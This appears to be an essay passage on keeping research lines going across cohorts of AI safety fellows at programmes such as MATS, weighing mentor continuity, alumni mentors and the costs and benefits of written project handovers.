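The simplest way to sustain a research line is to rely on a mentor who returns each year with the same agenda, but mentors don't always have time to return. Kidd said in January that Evan Hubinger had probably done more than anyone at MATS to help fellows define new agendas, and that Hubinger lacked the time to mentor in the next programme. A stream with two mentors would be safer, because one could carry on while the other took a break.

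Some alumni become mentors. PIBBSS reported that Adam Shai, an affiliate, was about to take on MATS fellows, and that Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician and 2024 fellow, planned to direct his students towards the research area he had entered through the fellowship. A professor who does this can keep a research line going for many years at little cost to AI safety funders.

When nobody stays to continue a project, the fellow could leave a written handover with working code, a list of what failed and the most promising next step. If every fellow spent three working days on one, it would cost $960 each at the current stipend, or about $115,000 for a cohort of 120. That is less than the cost of the lowest-paid resident for a year. If a handover saves the next fellow three weeks, the handovers save as much time as they take when one in five is used. A programme could improve on this by asking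 for handovers only on projects that a mentor would like somebody to continue.

Fellows have little reason to write good notes, though, because an employer is unlikely to ask for them. The programme would have to set aside time for the notes, check that another person could run the code, and make the notes easy to find. MATS's public research database lists published papers, and Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that fellows had produced much more than people can see there. He also said that MATS could probably build something useful from the data it holds, but hadn't thought about it. Labenz liked the idea of letting AI agents search an archive of everything fellows had tried.

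How much a chain of fellows could achieve depends on how long each one needs to catch up. Suppose four fellows work on the same question in turn, for twelve weeks each, and each round of work takes two weeks. If each fellow spends three weeks on orientation and two on writing, they complete twelve rounds in total, some of which will repeat earlier work. If a handover cuts orientation to one week, they complete sixteen. A single researcher with the same 48 weeks, who spends three on orientation and four on writing, completes twenty.

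For research that a person can pick up in a week, good handovers recover half of what the field loses when one researcher replaces another, with very little effort. They would help much less with theory. A fellow who inherits a half-finished proof may need a month to see why the obvious approaches fail, even if her predecessor has explained it clearly in writing, leaving her only eight weeks to work on it.
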